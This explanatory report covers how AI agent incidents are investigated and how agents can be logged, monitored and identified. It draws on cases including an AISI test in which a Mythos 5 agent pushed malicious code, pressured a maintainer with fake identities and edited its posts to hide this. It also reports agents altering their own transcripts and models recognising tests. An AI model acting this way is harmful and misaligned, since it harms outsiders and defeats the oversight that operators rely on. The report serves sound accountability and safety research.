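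Even accurate records were easy to misread. "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was an agent's name, and one agent using it had directed much of the work, but until their third visit the investigators thought it meant a stage of a project. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

The third visit took place only because METR had pointed out gaps in its evidence. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, which led METR to revise its report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for this extra access, since nothing in the agreement appears to have required it. But METR admits that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An air accident investigator with legal powers doesn't depend on an airline's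 invitation. In Bovens's sense, METR was a forum that could ask questions and pass judgement, within limits that OpenAI had helped to set, but could not impose consequences.

Anthropic agreed to different terms for METR's investigation of separate incidents in which, Anthropic reported, a misconfigured test connected Claude to the open internet. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are closer to what METR has asked for. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs where possible and to judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

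### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later in July, AISI had its own incident during the cybersecurity tests with internet access mentioned earlier. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was then common in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

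In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI had the agent's full transcript, but an investigator with only the public page might have been misled.

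AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. A week later, the institute published its first account, listing several contributing causes, most of them contextual in Ezell and colleagues' scheme. The task was hard, and faulty prompts in some runs made it appear unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

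AISI also blamed its own decision to allow open internet access. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Ezell and colleagues' three classes have no obvious place for this cause, although the aviation scheme they cite has separate levels for supervision and organisational practice. An investigator who looked only at the agent and its surroundings could miss the people who decided to run it that way.

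#### The replays

In August, AISI couldn't say how far the agent had treated its targets as part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the simulations mentioned earlier. They cut off the original transcript just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The harness had replaced the older history with a summary, and they added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program invented the outside world's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. By changing facts one at a time or several together, they could see which affected the model's behaviour and which affected only its answers.

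With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do real harm and was out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A lack of information about the maintainer therefore can't fully explain the attack. The original transcript alone could have supported only a much weaker finding, because it showed what the agent did with the information it had, but not what it would have done with more.

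Such replays are also limited because the model may treat them as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. They suspect that the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions comes from how its training carried over to long, difficult tasks. Checking this would require detailed information about the training, which they left out of their investigation.

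#### Where the two accounts differ

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. The two accounts agree on the main facts. Anthropic counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task, and AISI's count of ten includes the single GPT-5.6 Sol run. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

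Accounts differ on why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They may have been better trained or more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays but more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its conduct. If awareness explains most of the improvement, the model could behave worse in an office than it did in AISI's replays.

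AISI's first account would have met a 15-day deadline like the one in Article 73. The replays appeared 12 weeks after the incident, and the cause of the improvement is still disputed. A regulator that closed the case after the initial report would have known what the agent did, but not that the agent would probably have done the same thing with better information.

### Project Vend

An agent can also fail without attacking anyone. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, began Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel. It sold metal cubes at a loss, turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

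In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase of the trial. Newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and another agent acted as chief executive. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to routine procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent helped less, because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

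At about the same time, a similar system ran in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where it lost the money and the games console mentioned earlier. The reporters treated it as a challenge and talked the agent into giving stock away. After a chief executive agent joined it, they manipulated that agent too. Anthropic's own staff had also tried to trick their shopkeeper agent, but the reporters were new customers with good reason to test its limits.

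The customers, the length of the trial and details of the set-up all differed between the two offices, so the results can't show which difference mattered most. They do show that good results in the developer's office were a poor guide to results at the newspaper. Someone who had read only about the second phase would have expected a modest profit there.

### Who held the records

| | Hugging Face break-in | AISI test | Project Vend |
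|---|---|---|---|
| Held the records | OpenAI had the transcripts, the message board and the training details; Hugging Face had records of its own systems | AISI had the transcripts; GitHub, which hosted the software project, had the accounts and posts; the developers had the training details | Anthropic and Andon Labs had the agent's records; the *Journal* had its staff's side of the story |
| Investigated | OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR with a Redwood researcher | AISI and Anthropic, with a review by METR to follow | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
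| Published | METR, after OpenAI's redactions; OpenAI; Hugging Face | AISI in August and October; Anthropic in October | Anthropic and the *Journal* |
| What followed | OpenAI shut down the research model; California sued OpenAI | AISI notified GitHub and the people the agent had contacted, and paused its riskiest tests; by October it could resume most testing | Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures between the first and second phases |

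In the first two cases, the developers had the evidence about training, and the published investigations explain what the agents did much better than why they did it. The people affected had the least information. The software maintainer could see a suspicious contribution and some insistent strangers, but couldn't have known from them that a single agent in a government test was responsible for all of it.

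### From single cases to rates

A well-documented case shows that a failure is possible and how it unfolded. Since July 2026, developers can no longer argue that hundreds of separate agents are unlikely to organise a joint attack without instructions from a person. A developer that runs many agents at once now has a specific reason to check whether they can communicate.

Cases are much weaker evidence of how common a failure is. AISI's figures could be used to calculate a rate of 8% overall (10 of 122 runs), 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43) or 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). All three rates come from one difficult challenge with the filters off, so they can't be applied to an office agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count, because it could be counted as one incident or 700.

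Researchers need many comparable cases to estimate rates and find recurring causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analysing the causes of a single incident from looking for patterns across many, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage. Public databases contain many incidents, but Ezell and colleagues note that the databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which generally leave out the logs, system details and tool information that would reveal a cause. Entries that look alike may therefore have different causes.

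The detailed cases are also unusual, so they probably make everyday failures look easier to reconstruct than they are. OpenAI invited its investigators and gave them more material when they asked. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour and had recorded its tests in full, and Anthropic set up Project Vend to write about it. An ordinary business whose agent has treated people unfairly has little reason to invite investigators, and few complaints would justify $400,000 worth of computing. If a rejected candidate complained about the hiring firm, the investigator would have to start with the office manager's memory of a busy afternoon and whatever records the platform company had kept.

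## Monitoring, logs and identifiers in practice

Investigators can work only with records that someone chose to keep before anything went wrong. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for recruitment systems and other listed high-risk uses, and to put someone in charge who can stop the system. Engineers have developed ways to record what an agent does, check its actions as they happen and show outsiders whose agent is acting. Most of the necessary tools exist, but the people who monitor AI systems report that these tools work poorly together.

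### Logs, oversight and the stop button

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and follow how the system performs in use. The Article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, so the provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events matter. A log that only recorded "email sent" 300 times would not show which application led to which refusal.

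Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. In the hiring case, the agent runs on the platform company's servers, so the firm might have no logs to keep and would have to ask the platform company for a copy. Six months is a clear improvement on the 30 days that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs by default in 2025, but it may still be too short for a bias that becomes visible only after a year of hiring.

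Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

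A safe state is harder to define for an office agent than for a lift, which can stop at the next floor and open its doors. If the manager had stopped the agent after 180 of the 300 refusals, 180 candidates would already have had their letters and the other 120 would have heard nothing. Some of the work might also have continued. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can start other agents to do parts of its job, and that nobody has a dependable way to detect this. Stopping an agent can also cause failures in whatever relies on it.

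Stopping an agent achieves less if nobody can undo what it has already done. The firm can cancel an interview booking or write again to a candidate it rejected by mistake, but it can't get back a confidential file that the agent has sent to a stranger. A delay would often help more than a stop button. If the harness held every outgoing letter for an hour, the manager could check the outbox and delete them all before they were sent. The Act doesn't specifically require delays, but a provider that took seriously the duty to make outputs reversible would need something like a delay for messages and payments.

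The other obvious safeguard is to require approval before each step, but this becomes less effective the more it is used. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by the US standards agency's identity specialists, compares it to a known attack on login systems, in which the attacker sends repeated approval requests until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains its user to do the same, and the record of approvals is then no longer evidence that anyone made a decision. NIST mentions an alternative that some AI companies are developing, in which the user approves a "flight plan" of actions at the start. The office manager might have given more thought to one plan that said "read everything, draft the letters, send nothing" than to each of 300 separate prompts.

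### Three measures for seeing what agents do

Chan and colleagues compare three ways to find out where agents are operating and what they are doing: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They describe versions of each that range from barely to very intrusive, and don't call for anyone to adopt the measures immediately.

An agent identifier tells others that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. An email could carry a visible label, while a request to a website could carry code that only the website's software reads. A label that says only "AI agent" would tell the recipient that an agent is involved, while one that identifies a particular running copy would also let a regulator trace it. Chan and colleagues suggest linking the identifier to an "agent card", which could list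 the underlying system's test results and past incidents, this copy's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator that received complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. Nobody has to store a record, which makes it attractive to businesses that don't want a supplier to hold their confidential data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes abusive messages in a chat application without keeping the conversation. The software can detect only what it can recognise immediately, such as a forbidden action, a leaked password or a sudden burst of activity. In the hiring case, a monitor could have paused the agent when it began writing to hundreds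 of strangers, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it. It would probably have missed a skewed ranking, because each refusal looks ordinary on its own.

Investigators use activity logs to review what an agent did after the fact. The logs can contain anything from an occasional summary to every input and output, and both the agent's operator and the tool supplier can keep them. The operator's log is better for finding out how a tool affected the agent, and the supplier's log is better for finding out what the agent did to the tool. Investigators can also combine logs from several agents to see how a fault passed from one to another.

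Each measure is much weaker without the others. If a firm's agent rejects a candidate, the candidate can use an identifier to find out which firm to ask about the decision, but the firm can't answer without a log. Without an identifier, the candidate doesn't know whom to ask, even if a log contains the answer.

### One entry from the hiring log

Suppose the agent has just sent a refusal to the person who submitted application 212. A useful log entry might look like this.

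| Field | Entry | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15:42:10 | Platform company; mail service |
| Job and step | Job 1, step 846 | Platform company |
| Acting for | The firm, through the office manager's account | Platform company; the firm, which knows who was at the keyboard |
| Instruction | "Clear the hiring backlog" | Platform company; the firm |
| Model | Name and exact version | Platform company for the name it requested; model provider for the version that answered |
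| Material read | Application 212; the agent's ranking | Platform company, if it keeps inputs; the firm for the original application |
| Action | Send email to the candidate, with the text | Platform company; mail service |
| Permission | "Always allow", set by the office manager at 13:05 | Platform company |
| Human approval | None | Platform company; the firm, if someone checked outside the platform |
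| Stated reason | "Less relevant experience than shortlisted candidates" | Platform company; model provider, if it keeps outputs |
| Result | Accepted for delivery at 15:42:11 | Mail service |
| Selection criteria | Blank | Nobody, because the firm never wrote any |

The platform company could fill in most of this itself if it stored both what the agent read and what the agent did. It would need the model provider to confirm that the model had not changed during the afternoon, and the firm to say whether anyone had looked at the ranking on paper. The candidate could supply only the text of the email.

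From this entry, a regulator could establish within minutes that no person had approved the refusal and that the manager had switched approval off. Finding out why the agent ranked application 212 low would take longer, because the stated reason is only what the model wrote, and experiments have shown that models often leave out what influenced them. The blank last line may be the most useful. It shows that the firm gave the agent no criteria, so whatever standard the agent applied came from the model, the harness or the applications themselves.

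Whether the log includes the line "acting for" depends on how the agent logged in. If the manager had given the agent their own password, the mail service's log would list the manager as the sender of every refusal. NIST reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents, and that this leaves gaps in accountability because nobody can later tell the person's actions from the agent's. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

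### What a signed request proves

An agent with its own credentials can also prove to outsiders where its messages come from. RFC 9421, a 2024 internet standard called *HTTP Message Signatures*, describes how to sign a request to a website. For example, if the office agent wants to book a meeting room for the interviews on a hire company's website, it could sign its request so that the company can check who sent it. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the 2025 AI Agent Index that signed its requests.

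1. The platform company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. Before the booking goes out, the harness selects the parts of the request to protect, such as the website's name, the page and a digest (a short code computed from the booking details).
3. The harness writes these parts in a fixed layout. It adds the time, an expiry time, the name of the key and perhaps a random number that it will never use again.
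4. It computes a signature from this text with the private key.
5. It sends the booking with two extra lines. One lists the protected parts and the added details, and the other contains the signature.
6. The hire company's website looks up the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and tests the signature against it. If anyone has altered a protected part on the way, the test fails. The website can also refuse a request that has expired or that repeats an old random number.

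A successful test proves that someone with the matching private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that those parts arrived unchanged. Parts that the signature doesn't cover could have been altered. The test also doesn't prove that the key belongs to the platform company, because RFC 9421 doesn't specify how a website finds a key and links it to a company. Others have to agree on that separately. Anyone who steals the company's private key can produce valid signatures until the company withdraws it.

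A genuine signature identifies the platform company, which may run agents for thousands of customers. It does not show that the firm authorised the booking or that the agent is acting correctly. The signature would be just as valid if the agent were booking the wrong room, or 40 rooms. To show authority, the request would also need a credential specifying what the firm has allowed this agent to do, for how long and up to what price. NIST mentions several existing and emerging standards for limited permissions of this kind.

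Those permissions also have a weakness, which a reader raised in a comment on NIST's article. A person grants authority at one moment, but the agent may later change tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route to the goal. Every identity and permission along the way can be valid, and the result can still be something nobody meant to allow. In the hiring case, for example, the agent had permission to read the applications and to send mail.

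Signatures are still a large improvement on what many agents use now. A developer often gives an agent an API key, a long password that lets software use another company's service. According to NIST, such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. With signed requests, the hire company can also tell the platform company which request caused the trouble and when, and the platform company can find the customer in its own log.

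### Reports from people who monitor AI systems

The most detailed account of how monitoring works in practice comes from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. One workshop was for 33 experts from US federal agencies, one for 26 invited experts from outside government, and the largest for 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted what people said, and passages from the papers, into six kinds of monitoring. Applied to the hiring agent, they would cover questions such as these:

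- Functionality. Does the agent still read every application after a model update?
- Operations. Does the service stay available, and do its parts keep working together?
- Human factors. Does the manager read what they approve?
- Security. Can a candidate hide instructions to the agent in a CV?
- Compliance. Does the firm tell candidates what the law requires?
- Large-scale impacts. Are people with career breaks getting fewer interviews across many employers?

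Operations and compliance received relatively little attention in the workshops and the papers. This is a problem for the AI Act, which will rely on good logs and on someone checking them against the rules.

Participants described fragmented logging as an obstacle to monitoring operations, and NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, lists it among the main barriers. When different machines or companies run different parts of a system, each keeps its own record, and somebody has to combine the records afterwards. According to one paper in the review, messages between agents take time to arrive, so no one can capture the state of all the agents at the same instant. The order of events may then be uncertain. In the hiring log, the platform company's and mail service's clocks might differ by a few seconds, which is harmless for one email but could matter when hundreds of agents act on each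 other's messages.

Other obstacles are organisational and legal. Employees use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Participants also said it is often unclear how to respond when a monitor raises an alarm, or who has the power to act on it. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature.

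British regulators heard similar things from firms. Their joint forum, the DRCF, ran an innovation hub on agents from October 2025, with policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. Firms said that agents act and change far faster than the firms' review processes can follow, and suggested releasing new abilities in steps and monitoring them live. They also reported that an agent's authority becomes unclear when it keeps working long after the first instruction. One remedy is a permission that expires once its purpose is met, so that an agent told to find a mortgage stops when the customer has one. For agents from outside suppliers, firms proposed "Know-Your-Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, and a switch to shut an agent down when something goes wrong.

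Both accounts are self-reports. Because people in different jobs described the same difficulties independently, they are good evidence that those difficulties exist, but not of how common or serious they are. NIST invited participants to its two smaller workshops for their expertise, asked them mainly about gaps and barriers, and worked from notes instead of recordings. Its attendance figures add up to 216, although it also gives a total of over 250. The DRCF published only a short list of takeaways, and firms that sell identity checks or dislike paperwork had an interest in the views they gave. Participants were also unlikely to volunteer that their company could monitor its agents well but had decided not to pay for it.

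The NIST material is also old for this field. The review ends with papers from June 2025, a year before hundreds of OpenAI's agents set up their own message board. Some of those agents experimented with altering their own transcripts, which makes the shortage of good monitoring look more serious. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, and these may also apply to companies that use such agents. One practice is to check and protect the monitors themselves. The practices concern agents that take significant actions without instructions and breach their operator's controls, so they would hardly apply to an office agent that treated candidates unfairly while doing what its settings allowed.

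### Standards at the end of 2026

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching the security and identity of agents. In a draft concept paper published the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked companies how to identify agents and manage their keys.

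It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The notice also says that the project to demonstrate the technology is still at the planning stage. NIST has published a summary of the comments and some articles, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". Companies have been deploying agents throughout the ten months of consultation, which isn't slow for a standards body.

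The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the planned demonstration also isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might be. Those agents are the hardest case, because a company can fairly easily issue credentials to the agents on its own network, but the hire company in the booking example has no such control over the agents that visit its website. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, industry coalitions told NIST that current bot-detection systems try to block all automation and can't recognise an agent that a person has properly authorised. The coalitions want a standard way to bind an agent to the human who gave it authority.

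NIST says many vendors are building registries and credentials for agents inside companies, while work on credentials that tie consumers' agents to their users is at an early stage. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, US federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. At a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produced RFC 9421, participants discussed identifying agents in two working groups and in a session on tracing delegation. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that most of these problems are decades old and that AI increases their speed and scale.

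### Objections to watching agents

Flanagan also asks how identifying an agent affects the person it acts for, a concern Chan and colleagues take seriously. If agents do people's shopping, correspondence and banking, a record of the agents' activities also shows what those people do, and a government or company could abuse it. Leaving users' names out of the identifiers may not protect them, because the times and details of an agent's activities can reveal its user. The hiring log would also give a company the details of several hundred applicants who have never dealt with that company.

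In reply, Chan and colleagues propose limiting who sees what. A researcher might get only totals, an auditor might get records without names, and an investigator might get named records after showing an independent body a good reason. The platform company could also log a reference to application 212 and a digest of it, and leave the application itself with the firm. An investigator could then check that the file the firm produced was the one the agent read, provided the firm had kept it. On balance, the privacy objection is a strong reason to keep less data and protect it better, but candidates still need some record to contest a decision about them.

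Concentration of power is harder to address. If banks and large websites accept only agents from certified companies, people will have to use those companies, even if they dislike the terms or how closely the companies watch their customers. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for certifying agents cheaply. Websites could then recognise agents from small suppliers, and block any that misbehave, as easily as they could with agents from large suppliers. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for riskier services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, so that most personal use would not need them.

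Workshop participants often complained about cost, particularly for long agent tasks. One said that monitoring needs customers' support, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. The main expense is probably reading the logs rather than storing them. If the hiring agent made four log entries for each of 300 applications, the 1,200 entries might take up no more space than a few photographs. But at a minute per entry, a person would need 20 hours to review work that the agent finished in an afternoon.

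Nobody needs to read them all, however. If the agent had overlooked part of the application in 10% of cases, a reviewer who spent two hours following 30 randomly chosen applications from start to finish would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). Software can pick out unusual entries for a person to examine, although the AI readers in METR's investigation made mistakes that people were slow to notice. Sampling works for faults that a reviewer can recognise in a single case, but it helps less with a slight bias, which shows up only in a comparison of many similar candidates.

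The most serious objection to monitoring is that it misses the people it is most needed for. Anyone can download an open-weight model, build an agent around it and run it on their own computer, with no platform company to keep a log or sign a request. One workshop participant described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Even finding out who is running the agent may be hard, as in the matplotlib case.

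Chan and colleagues suggest two points of control. Large numbers of agents need a lot of computing power, so cloud companies could ask big customers what they are running. Nearly every agent also needs other companies' services, and those companies could turn away agents without an identifier. Neither control would stop a determined person with a good computer and an agent that imitates human browsing, but both would make large-scale abuse harder. They would also give cloud companies and websites more power over everyone else. The objection that people can evade these controls matters little for the hiring firm, which bought an ordinary office agent from an ordinary supplier.

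### Whether regulators can use the records

Records lead to accountability only if a forum can obtain and understand them. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority that gives its reasons can demand a high-risk system's logs from the provider. But understanding the logs takes people with technical skills, and regulators compete with the companies they regulate to hire them.

Rao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that many US federal agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. One workshop participant complained that months can pass before a new recruit starts work. By the time the NIST study was published, four of the eight people who wrote it had left the agency. People change jobs for many reasons, but a small team that loses half its specialists has to rebuild much of its knowledge.

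Investigating an incident can take a great deal of work, as METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in did even with OpenAI's cooperation and free computing. The AI Office may one day have to examine an incident on that scale without help from the company involved. National authorities will instead face many small complaints about agents in offices, shops and schools, each too minor to justify a long investigation.

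For small complaints, a regulator could save effort by making companies do the first analysis. It could require a platform company to compare outcomes across all the customers using its agent for recruitment, then check a sample of the log entries itself. It could also collect entries like the one for application 212 from 50 employers, along with the applications, and see how candidates with career breaks fared. Both approaches depend on companies recording the same fields in the same way. Participants in the NIST workshops said that no common standard for this exists, so a regulator that tried either approach now would spend much of its time working out how to read each company's log.
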